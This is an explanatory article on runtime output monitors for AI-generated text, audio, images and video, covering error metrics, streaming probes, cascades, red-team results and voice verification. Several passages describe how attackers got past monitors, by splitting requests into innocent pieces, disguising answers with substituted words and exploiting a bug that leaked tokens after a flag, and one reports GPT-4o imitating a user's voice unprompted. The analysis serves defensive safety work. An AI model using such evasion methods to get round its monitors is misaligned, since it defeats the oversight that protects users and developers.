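# Runtime monitors for generated audio, images and video, compared with text monitors

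## What is an output monitor, and how are its errors counted?

Generative AI models turn a request, called a prompt, into text, speech, images or video. The companies that offer these models forbid some outputs, such as sexual images of real people or help with building weapons, and run separate software to look for them. An output monitor is the part of that software that checks what the model produces. It can block an output, interrupt it partway through or report it for review. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) uses the name "filtered generation" for the simplest arrangement, in which a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes, here safe and unsafe) screens each output and a refusal replaces any that it labels unsafe.

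Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training does not always work, so monitors are still needed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that they add further systems at deployment because current training techniques are not robust enough against people who set out to misuse a model. A monitor has the same job in every medium, but what it can read, and how soon, depends on how the output is generated.

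### Where a monitor sits on the path of a request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three checks on a request to ChatGPT for a picture. First, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and blocks violations before they reach the image generator. OpenAI lists this step under "refusals", but it is an input filter because the check is separate from the generator. A second input filter then reads the prompt together with any picture the user has uploaded for editing. After the generator runs, the model used in the second filter also inspects the finished image before the user sees it. This last check is the output monitor.

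Some safeguards act only after an output has been delivered. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers who look through conversations offline, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Such a review may prevent the next harmful output, but it comes too late to stop the one already delivered. Watermarks are also used after release, to help software recognise AI-made media.

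A model's own refusal is different from a block by the monitor. The refusal is itself an output, and a monitor should let it through. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, separate the layers by assigning every request exactly one of four outcomes: the input filter blocked it, the model refused, the output monitor blocked the response, or the user got an answer. A single figure for "harmful requests stopped" would combine the first three outcomes, so readers couldn't tell how many requests the monitor stopped.

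An output monitor checks only what the input filters let through and the model did not refuse to make. Violations should therefore be rarer among these outputs than among the incoming prompts, and those that remain have already got past at least one check. The monitor can also catch a harmful output from a prompt that gave no sign of harm, which no input filter can do.

A monitor can work before the model's output is finished. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, lists the model's internal computations as a place to monitor, alongside its inputs and outputs. A small classifier that reads the model's internal states is called a probe.

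### What each medium gives a monitor to read

A language model writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes each token from everything before it and, in ordinary generation, never goes back to change one. The beginning of an answer is therefore already in its final form while the rest is being written, and a streaming monitor can judge it as it grows. The monitor that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built for Anthropic's Claude models in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads tokens in batches as the model samples them. However, a harmful answer can begin with the same words as a harmless one, and a monitor that has seen only those words can't tell the two apart. A text monitor can also use evidence from inside the model. The model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, for every token. A probe like that of Kramár and colleagues reuses those numbers,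 so the only added computation is the probe itself, which is small.

Speech systems come in two designs. The older one is a chain in which speech recognition turns the user's voice into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. A text monitor can therefore check the words of the reply before anyone hears them, but it cannot check the voice or tone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* contrasts this chain with a single model that handles incoming and outgoing audio together. Such a model is "full-duplex", meaning that it listens while it talks. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, GPT-Live chooses its next action, such as talking, waiting or interrupting, many times a second.

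A monitor of continuous speech has to work before the turn is finished, using the sound so far and perhaps a transcript (the text that speech recognition software extracts from the sound). Words the user has already heard can't be taken back, so the remedies apply to what comes next. Those in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) include steering or interrupting the reply, playing a spoken safety message and, in higher-risk cases, ending the conversation.

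Most image generators start from random noise and remove it over a number of steps. They work on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the image, and a decoder turns it into pixels only after the last step. A monitor that waits for the pixels can judge the complete picture, but by then the system has used all the computing time needed to make it.

It is possible to look earlier, and the reason is a piece of simple algebra. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, sets it out for flow matching, a common method of training such generators. Call the initial noise x₀ and the finished latent x₁. Training places the unfinished latent on a straight line between them, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished):

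x_t = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · x₀

The direction of travel along this line is v = x₁ − x₀, and the network's task at each step is to predict v. Putting v into the first equation and rearranging gives

x₁ = x_t + (1 − t) · v

The network's prediction at any step also yields an estimate of the finished latent, without another run of the network. In an example from *InGuard*, a recognisable scene appears in this estimate at steps 2 and 3 of a sequence numbered 0 to 8, while the current latent still looks noisy. The estimate would be exact if the network predicted v exactly, but it predicts something like an average over the images that could still emerge, so early estimates are rough.

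In-generation detection means judging an image from its unfinished state. *FlowGuard* (2026) does this at a few selected early steps and stops generation if the risk score reaches a set threshold. An unfinished image is a rough version of the whole picture, whereas an unfinished text answer contains the exact words written so far. The user normally sees neither the latent nor the estimate of the finished image, so a late verdict wastes computing time but doesn't expose the user to harmful content.

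Some image generators build an image in sequence instead of starting from noise. OpenAI (2025) describes the one in GPT-4o as autoregressive, unlike its earlier DALL·E. Each part of the image depends on the parts before it, much as a language model builds a sentence.

Video generators mostly remove noise too, usually from all the frames of a clip together, so no frame is complete until the last step. The natural time to run a monitor is therefore after generation, as OpenAI does with the output check described in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers video frames, written descriptions of the scene and transcripts of the sound. A newer type of generator doesn't process all the frames together, so that it can stream the clip. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), Cao, Ding and colleagues study one that makes a clip of 81 frames, about five seconds,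 in seven chunks and releases each chunk as soon as the decoder has produced its frames. Because viewers can see the start of a clip before the end exists, Cao and colleagues measure exposure, the number of harmful frames shown before the monitor acts. Each chunk is a latent shortly before the decoder turns it into pixels, and a monitor that reads the generator's internal states can check it during that interval.

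### Thresholds and error rates

Most monitors compute a score s(x) for an output x and flag the output if the score is greater than a threshold τ. For example, OpenAI's free moderation model returns both a score and a verdict for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Lowering τ catches more violations but also flags more harmless material, and raising it does the reverse. An error rate therefore describes a monitor at one threshold, and two monitors are hard to compare unless their thresholds produce the same rate of one kind of error.

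Once the threshold is fixed, every output falls into one of four groups. A violating output is either caught or missed; a harmless one is either a false alarm or correctly passed. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- recall = caught / (caught + missed), the share of violating outputs that the monitor catches
- false-positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correctly passed), the share of harmless outputs that it flags
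- precision = caught / (caught + false alarms), the share of flagged outputs that really violate the policy
- flag rate = (caught + false alarms) / all outputs
- base rate = (caught + missed) / all outputs, the share of outputs that violate the policy

Published figures often give the complement of recall or of the false-positive rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses a missed-attack rate, which is 1 minus recall, and a benign pass rate, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. For Sora 2, OpenAI labels recall "not_unsafe" and the avoidance of false blocks "not_overrefuse".

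Recall is measured only on outputs that violate the policy, and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. Precision is calculated from both groups, so it depends on how common violations are. Suppose, for example, that a service produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 violate its policy, a base rate of 0.1%. Its monitor has a recall of 96% and blocks every output it flags.

| | False-positive rate 3% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
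|---|---|---|
| Violating outputs caught | 96 | 96 |
| Violating outputs missed | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless outputs blocked | 2,997 | about 50 |
| Flag rate | 3.1% | 0.15% |
| Precision | about 3% | about 66% |

A false-positive rate of 3% sounds respectable, yet about 97 of every 100 blocks hit somebody who had done nothing wrong. Better recall would hardly help: if the monitor caught all 100 violations, precision would rise only from 3.1% to 3.2%. With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate, the general formula is

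precision = r · b / (r · b + f · (1 − b))

When b is small and r is near 1, f must be about as small as b for half the flags to be right. In the example, f would have to be just under 0.1%. Precision on a test set can mislead because it depends on how many of the items violate the policy. If half of them do, the same formula gives the monitor with the 3% false-positive rate a precision of 97%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after it. In a cascade, a check that takes little computing time runs on everything and sends suspicious items to a more accurate check. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computing time, and the user may notice nothing. A false alarm that ends a phone call or withholds a film harms the user.

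The unit of counting matters too, especially for streaming monitors, which judge one output many times. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless chunks and a reply has 20 chunks. If the errors are independent, the monitor will interrupt about 1% of harmless replies. Errors within one reply probably tend to cluster, which would make the true figure lower, so the rate per reply can't be calculated from the rate per chunk alone. Cao and colleagues address this by basing their threshold on the highest score that each harmless stream reaches, which limits the chance that such a stream ever triggers a flag.

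### Adversarial tests and ordinary traffic

Violations are rare in ordinary use, so developers who want to measure recall have to provoke them. For Sora 2, OpenAI gathered thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get forbidden material out of a system. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is meant to comply rather than refuse, and then ran the product's safety checks on the results. This tests the checks more or less on their own. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI instead tested the whole system and sorted the results into safe images, blocked attempts and unsafe images that would have reached the user. These totals don't separate attempts blocked by the input filters from those blocked by the output monitor, so they can't be used to calculate the output monitor's recall.

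Neither sort of test shows how often users meet harmful material. OpenAI says its image figures do not represent how often actual users send such prompts. Even a test made from real requests can be unrepresentative. One of the GPT-Live evaluations uses recordings from people who agreed to share them, but OpenAI built it around cases that its earlier voice models had handled badly. The results measure how well the model responds to hard cases, and OpenAI calls them "not prevalence weighted".

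A monitor's flag rate, the share of outputs it flags, can be measured on ordinary traffic without knowing which outputs violated the policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on Anthropic's monitors, uses 5,000 randomly sampled user conversations to estimate how many additional refusals the monitors cause. Cunningham and colleagues used a month-long shadow deployment, a trial in which a monitor scores live traffic without acting on it. Since every false alarm is also a flag, a low flag rate guarantees a low false-positive rate. But the flag rate is almost no help in estimating recall, because a monitor that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero and misses every violation. Labelling the sample by hand would not help much either, because at a base rate of 0.1%, 5,000 outputs contain about five violations.

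Researchers therefore tend to measure the two kinds of error on separate material, as Kramár and colleagues do with one group of harmless datasets and another of attacks. To calculate precision, they also need a base rate from elsewhere, and they often assume one. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in the material that AI agents read, treats its test data as live traffic in which 1% of items carry an attack. Raising the base rate in the invented example from 0.1% to 1% increases the precision of the monitor with the 3% false-positive rate from 3% to 24%, although the monitor is unchanged.

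## How do text monitors check an answer while it is being written?

A streaming monitor checks an answer many times before it is finished. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that this adds two kinds of error to the ordinary misses and false alarms. The monitor may stop an answer because of its opening, although the rest would have been harmless, or it may flag a harmful answer only after the user has read the harmful part.

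Anthropic has published a detailed account of the streaming monitors on its Claude models, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the monitor should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to generate training examples from such a list. The system combined an input filter with a separate output monitor. After every token, the output monitor estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

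In one of their tests, which used a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system, 14% of attacks succeeded against Claude's safety training alone. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output monitor reduced it to 0.5%. However, the prototype those people attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use.

### Judging the answer together with its request

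In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described a new design, Constitutional Classifiers++, after further testing exposed two weaknesses in the old one. Attackers could break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, which the input filter let through. They could also make the model disguise its answer, for example by replacing sensitive words with harmless ones. The output monitor could miss this because it read only the answer, and the key to the disguise was sometimes in the request.

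Such disguises also make the model less capable. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. Because the loss varies so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce capability less.

The new design uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of its request. It first checks the prompt alone, as an input filter does. It then checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far, storing its earlier computations so that it doesn't have to repeat them.

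Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that obtain answers to more than five of eight forbidden weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. But the exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output monitor it replaced, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from context rather than size. The larger model increased the computation needed for monitoring by half.

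A monitor that sees the request may learn to judge the request alone. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that in most collections of training answers, nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token. A monitor can score well on such data while ignoring the answer, but it would block a careful reply to a worrying question and miss a harmful reply to an innocent one.

### A probe for everything and a classifier for the rest

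Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed for monitoring by using a cascade. In their first version, a small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger one. This cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, although a good part of the reduction came from a more efficient second model. The small model accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to read every exchange.

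The final version replaces the small model with a probe, which needs less computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate monitor needs about 8 billion.

In production the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each of the two produces a raw score, or logit, which is positive when harm is more likely than not. The system combines them:

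z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.7, so a confident classifier score can outweigh the probe's. The combination works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The system refuses 0.05% of all queries, or roughly one refusal for every 110 exchanges that the probe escalates.

Kramár and colleagues use a different rule in their cascade for Gemini. The probe's classification is final when its score is very low or very high, and only the cases in between, around 8% of the total, go to a large language model. The cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, but the margins of error were wide and the tests covered only prompts.

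The first monitor in a cascade should have a low threshold for flagging answers, because later monitors can correct its false alarms but not its misses. *PGuard* (2026), an Alibaba paper about a monitor built into the model, demonstrates this on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Adding a second monitor that reasons about each flagged answer raised the average score from 95.16 to 96.72, entirely through better precision. On ordinary instructions, it reduced the share of blocked answers from 0.215% to 0.056%.

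### Training a probe on unfinished answers

The probe is a short formula. At token t it takes the hidden states from all of the model's layers, joined into one long list ψ_t, and computes

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the training procedure works with the average of the last 16 scores:

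m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose a monitor averages scores over the last 16 tokens, and a negative average means the text is harmless. If 15 tokens score −4 and one stray token scores +20, the average is −2.5, so the text still counts as harmless. If text scoring −4 per token turns harmful and every new token scores +4, the average reaches zero after eight tokens. Smoothing therefore prevents some false alarms but slightly delays real ones. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with a window of about 16 tokens, and worse results with much shorter or longer windows. In live use, they replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

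A harder problem is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two answers can have the same harmless opening even if one later turns harmful. If every token takes the label of its whole answer, that opening is labeled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe's best prediction for the opening is then a 0.5 probability of harm, although nothing in it is harmful. Raised scores on ordinary openings cause false alarms, and in streaming a single false alarm ends the answer.

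Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise:

w_t = e^(m_t) / Σ_s e^(m_s)

L = Σ_t w_t · H(y, p̄_t)

Here y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and p̄_t is the probability calculated from the smoothed score m_t. H is the cross-entropy, −y · ln p̄_t − (1 − y) · ln(1 − p̄_t), which grows as p̄_t moves away from y. The weights w_t add up to 1, and tokens with high scores get most of the weight.

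A harmful answer of 100 tokens might have a smoothed score of −4 on the first 90 and +4 on the last 10. The first 90 tokens get about 0.3% of the weight, so the probe is penalized very little for scoring them as harmless. If the same scores occur in a harmless answer, the last 10 tokens get 99.7% of the weight and the penalty is large. The probe therefore learns to keep its scores low until evidence of harm appears and to avoid confident false alarms.

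Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, tested a monitor that also reads a model's internal states. Without such a correction, when they gave every token the label of its whole answer, the monitor raised 137 false alarms and missed 10 harmful answers. They then moved the training labels gradually towards the point where the monitor's own scores began to rise. False alarms fell to 38, but misses rose to 31.

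The overall measure is the F1 score, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). In streaming, it rose from 87.7% to 93.6% between the two versions. On finished answers the two versions scored almost the same, 92.7% and 93.7%, so a test on finished answers would hardly have revealed the problem in streaming.

The method of combining token scores matters most in long texts. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that were mostly close to a million tokens long. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks, because a short harmful request has almost no effect on the average. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks but flagged 82% of harmless prompts, because stray high scores are more likely in a long text. Their preferred probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks and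 flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts.

### What the four versions cost and how well they hold

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of Anthropic's system:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
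| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the production system needs less than a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total increase of about 1% in the cost of running Claude. However, the final system refused slightly more queries than either intermediate system.

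The evidence on security is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. At the oldest design's rate, that many attempts would produce three to four vulnerabilities on average, but if attempts were independent, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. These results support the view that the production system is about as secure as its predecessors, which use more compute, but there is too little data to establish that it is more secure.

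The two refusal rates published for Anthropic's 2025 system, 0.38% and 0.073%, come from different versions measured in different ways. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested covered chemical weapons and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. The 0.073% is the refusal rate in the first week of live use of a later system, which had the same two-part design but used different underlying models and rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

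Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to 0.38%. The drop from 0.073% is about 32%. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is a flag rate, so it includes any justified refusals.

A streaming monitor can flag a harmful answer too late, after much of it has reached the user. Cunningham and colleagues also ran the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. They counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged the answer at any point, even near the end, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success.

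### Tokens, sentences or whole answers

A single token means little by itself, so some researchers prefer to check whole sentences. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model with 4 billion parameters as the monitor. The main model writes into a hidden buffer. While it writes one sentence, the monitor checks the previous one together with everything before it, and the user sees only text that has passed.

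Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with two versions of Qwen3Guard, a family of open monitors. One judges whole answers and the other judges tokens. The table gives averages over five test sets. A harmless answer counts as flagged if the monitor raises a flag at any point.

| Monitor | Designed to judge | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
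| Qwen3Guard-Gen | whole answers | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | tokens | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| SentGuard | sentences | 90.5% | 7.4% |

Wei and colleagues found the opposite order. In one of their tests, ADTGuard, which checks every token, had a streaming F1 score of 93.6%, compared with 92.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 82.9% for SentGuard. But in that test they ran SentGuard every ten tokens, although it was trained to check at the ends of sentences. When they let it check sentence by sentence on three public datasets, the difference shrank to between one and two points, and SentGuard was ahead on one of the three.

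Training on unfinished answers seems to matter more than the choice of unit. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete answers, it caught 61% of harmful answers within two sentences on WildGuardTest, one of their five test sets, compared with 89% after they added partial answers to the training data. The F1 score of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which was made for complete answers, fell from 93.4% to 88.1% when Wei and colleagues used it on partial ones.

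The delay depends on whether the check can run while the model is writing. Yu and colleagues estimated it by replaying answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. If the model pauses after every chunk, the checks add 576 milliseconds. If it keeps writing into a buffer during the checks, they add only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because each check finishes before the next chunk is written. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes chunks faster than the monitor can check them, and the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds. A single check at the end also takes 36 milliseconds, but the user must either wait for the whole answer or read it unchecked.

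ADTGuard adds 2.33 milliseconds to every token. In a test with 1,024 output tokens, this lengthened the request by 12%, from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. *PGuard* also reads internal states, but it can wait ten tokens between scores and still account for the tokens in between. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it reduced the output rate by 0.8% to 2.3%. The two slowdowns aren't directly comparable, because Wei and colleagues tested ADTGuard on a much smaller model and handled one request at a time.

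Monitors of this kind can be about as accurate as separate ones. The best version of PGuard averaged an F1 score of 0.860 on answers, compared with 0.866 for Qwen3Guard-Gen and 0.830 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

Text monitors often flag harmful answers early. PGuard flagged 86% of the harmful answers it detected within the first tenth of their length. That figure leaves out the answers it missed, and it may partly reflect the shortcut described in *HaloGuard 2.0*, since early detection is easy when answers are harmful from the start. SentGuard's results fit this explanation. It caught 96% of harmful answers in the first sentence on one older dataset, but only 55% on StreamSafe, which Yu and colleagues built to include answers that become harmful gradually. By the second sentence, it had caught 90% of the harmful answers in StreamSafe.

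### Narrow topics and determined experts

Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is not directly comparable with SentGuard's 7.4% because the two monitors do different jobs. Constitutional Classifiers++ screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, subjects that few ordinary conversations come close to. SentGuard covers eight categories of harm, and some of its test sets contain harmless material chosen because monitors tend to flag it.

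Monitors can be compared somewhat more fairly on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of it. PGuard, which covers nine broad areas of risk, flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of the responses, although some of those flags may have been correct. It flagged at most 0.24% on a collection of simple instructions. A false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on how many subjects the monitor covers and what its users talk about.

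An average over all traffic also hides the effect on people who work close to a forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the newer system's probe alone, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to broader subjects, which has caused more false alarms. According to its system card (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Fable 5 has additional safeguards against tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that check both requests and outputs. When they block a request, a less capable model handles it instead. Anthropic expected many false positives at first and accepted them because misuse in biology could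 be catastrophic.

Anthropic describes choosing the threshold as setting a "safety margin", a band of harmless or low-risk requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It kept a wide margin in cybersecurity for the later Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable in that field. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

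A system can respond to a flag without blocking the answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers at once, each for a particular harm. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply.

According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when the tester did not try to evade them. An automated attacker, which had 400 turns and could go back after a block, succeeded in 5.4% of cases, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. These figures measure all the safeguards together, not the output monitor alone. Anthropic adds that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real use.

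Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, can also make a system look safer than it is. Participants in Anthropic's programme found no single attack that made the two-stage cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a field, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The production system's bounty results are therefore weak evidence that experts could not find such an attack on it.

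A monitor can also correctly flag an answer but fail to stop it immediately. During the 2025 programme, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer.

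## How does a system check that a generated voice is a permitted one?

Even if every word of a spoken answer is harmless, the answer can break a rule that has no equivalent in text by using a real person's voice without their consent. To catch this, the system has to compare the voice with a recording of a known speaker. This technique is called speaker verification, and companies also use it to confirm callers' identities.

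### From a recording to a decision

A neural network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Buitrago and Hernando (2026), in *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, trained such a network to identify the speaker of each training clip, then removed the final layer, which picks the speaker. The remaining layers compute numbers for every short stretch of sound and pool them over time, so a clip of any length produces an embedding of the same size.

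The system also needs a reference for the permitted voice. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* describes averaging the embeddings of one or more clips known to be genuine (*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) uses an existing verification network for this). The system then compares the new embedding e with the reference r by their cosine similarity:

cos(e, r) = (e · r) / (|e| · |r|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The system accepts the voice if the similarity reaches a threshold. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two genuine clips of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8.

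A false acceptance occurs when the system accepts the wrong voice, and a false rejection occurs when it rejects the right one. For a monitor that blocks unpermitted voices, the false-acceptance rate is 1 minus recall, and the false-rejection rate is the false-positive rate. Changing the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so researchers often report the equal error rate (EER), which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

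Short clips make the test much harder. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification*, cut recordings of celebrities to different lengths and measured the EER of a standard network:

| Length of clip | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Full recording | 2.05% |
| 2 seconds | 5.39% |
| 1 second | 12.82% |
| Half a second | 26.83% |

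Half a second of speech contains perhaps two syllables, so the embedding depends heavily on which sounds the person made. Over a longer clip, differences between sounds tend to average out. Zhao and colleagues tried to compensate for short clips by synthesising more speech in the same voice, but this reduced the EER by only 10% to 16%. Noise also causes errors, because the network computes the embedding from the whole recording, including the effects of the room and the microphone.

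A speaker's embedding can also shift when they change language. Buitrago and Hernando calculated each bilingual person's average embedding in each language, using individual embeddings of length 1. The average moved by 0.43 between Spanish and Galician, which have similar sounds, and by 0.79 between Spanish and Portuguese, which differ more. They chose a network known to depend strongly on language, so embeddings from other networks may shift less.

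### The voice classifier on GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o generates speech directly, so it can produce voices other than the one selected for it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI had made preset voices with actors and trained the model to keep to them. It also added a separate streaming classifier that checked the audio during generation. If the voice did not match the selected preset, the system blocked the output and ended the conversation.

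This is a fairly easy form of speaker verification. OpenAI could collect plenty of reference speech for a handful of voices, and the audio came straight from the model rather than through a microphone. The classifier also only had to check whether the voice matched the chosen one, not identify the speaker.

OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on assorted human recordings. Recall, counted per conversation, was 1.0. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

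That precision can't be carried over to real traffic, because OpenAI does not give the share of violations in the test. When recall is perfect, the formula for precision can be rearranged to give the false-positive rate f from the precision p and the base rate b in the test:

f = (b / (1 − b)) · ((1 − p) / p)

If half the test items were violations, a precision of 0.96 implies a false-positive rate of about 4.2%. If one in a hundred was, it implies about 0.04%. Suppose the classifier then monitors a million conversations, and the model imitates someone in 100 of them:

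| Violations in the test | Implied false-positive rate | Harmless conversations ended | Precision on this traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | about 41,700 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.04% | about 420 | 19% |

The published precision fits both rows equally well, although one classifier would end about a hundred times as many harmless conversations as the other.

OpenAI reports perfect recall only for "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice and does not say how many it tested. If it tested 100, a classifier with a true recall of 97% would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. The score is also per conversation, so it does not measure how much of an imitation the user hears before the classifier catches it. The results on short clips suggest that the first second is the hardest to judge.

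OpenAI also warned that the system might disconnect more conversations than necessary when people were not speaking English. If both tests had the same share of violations, the difference between 0.96 and 0.95 means a false-positive rate about a quarter higher. OpenAI doesn't give a cause. One possible cause is that a preset voice shifts away from its reference when it speaks another language, as the bilingual speakers' voices did.

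OpenAI published no comparable error rates for a voice classifier on GPT-Live, its newer voice model, and the July 2026 system card does not mention the classifier built for GPT-4o. The card describes red-teaming that covered impersonation, with the system-level safeguards switched off. It also lists voice cloning and impersonation among the areas where the models were "policy-compliant by default", which is evidence about the models' own behaviour rather than about a monitor.

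### Proving consent to a cloned voice

Voice-cloning software reproduces a person's voice from a recording. Checking permission is harder for a cloning service than it was for OpenAI with its preset voices, because each customer submits a new voice and the service must find out whether the speaker agreed to have it cloned. In one common method, a form of input filter, the service asks the speaker to record a consent statement and compares that recording with the sample to be cloned.

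OpenAI now offers cloned voices to eligible customers and requires a spoken consent statement. The speaker must read a fixed sentence, and the check fails if they depart from the script. For use with GPT-Live, the voice sample must contain at least five seconds of speech, and the service rejects it if the speaker does not match the one in the consent recording. Speechify, another cloning service, returns one error when the speaker misreads the phrase and a different one when the consent recording "isn't the voice being cloned". Microsoft requires the statement to be in the same language as the training recordings, which would also keep any comparison of the two within one language.

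These checks have more audio and more time than a streaming monitor, because they can use a recording of ten seconds or more and nobody is waiting for the next word. Genuine owners of a voice still fail them sometimes. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises people to avoid background noise, speak in the style of the original recording and make the two recordings sound alike. Someone who uses up every attempt can try again after 24 hours or ask support staff to intervene. A false rejection here causes a delay, whereas in GPT-4o it ended the conversation.

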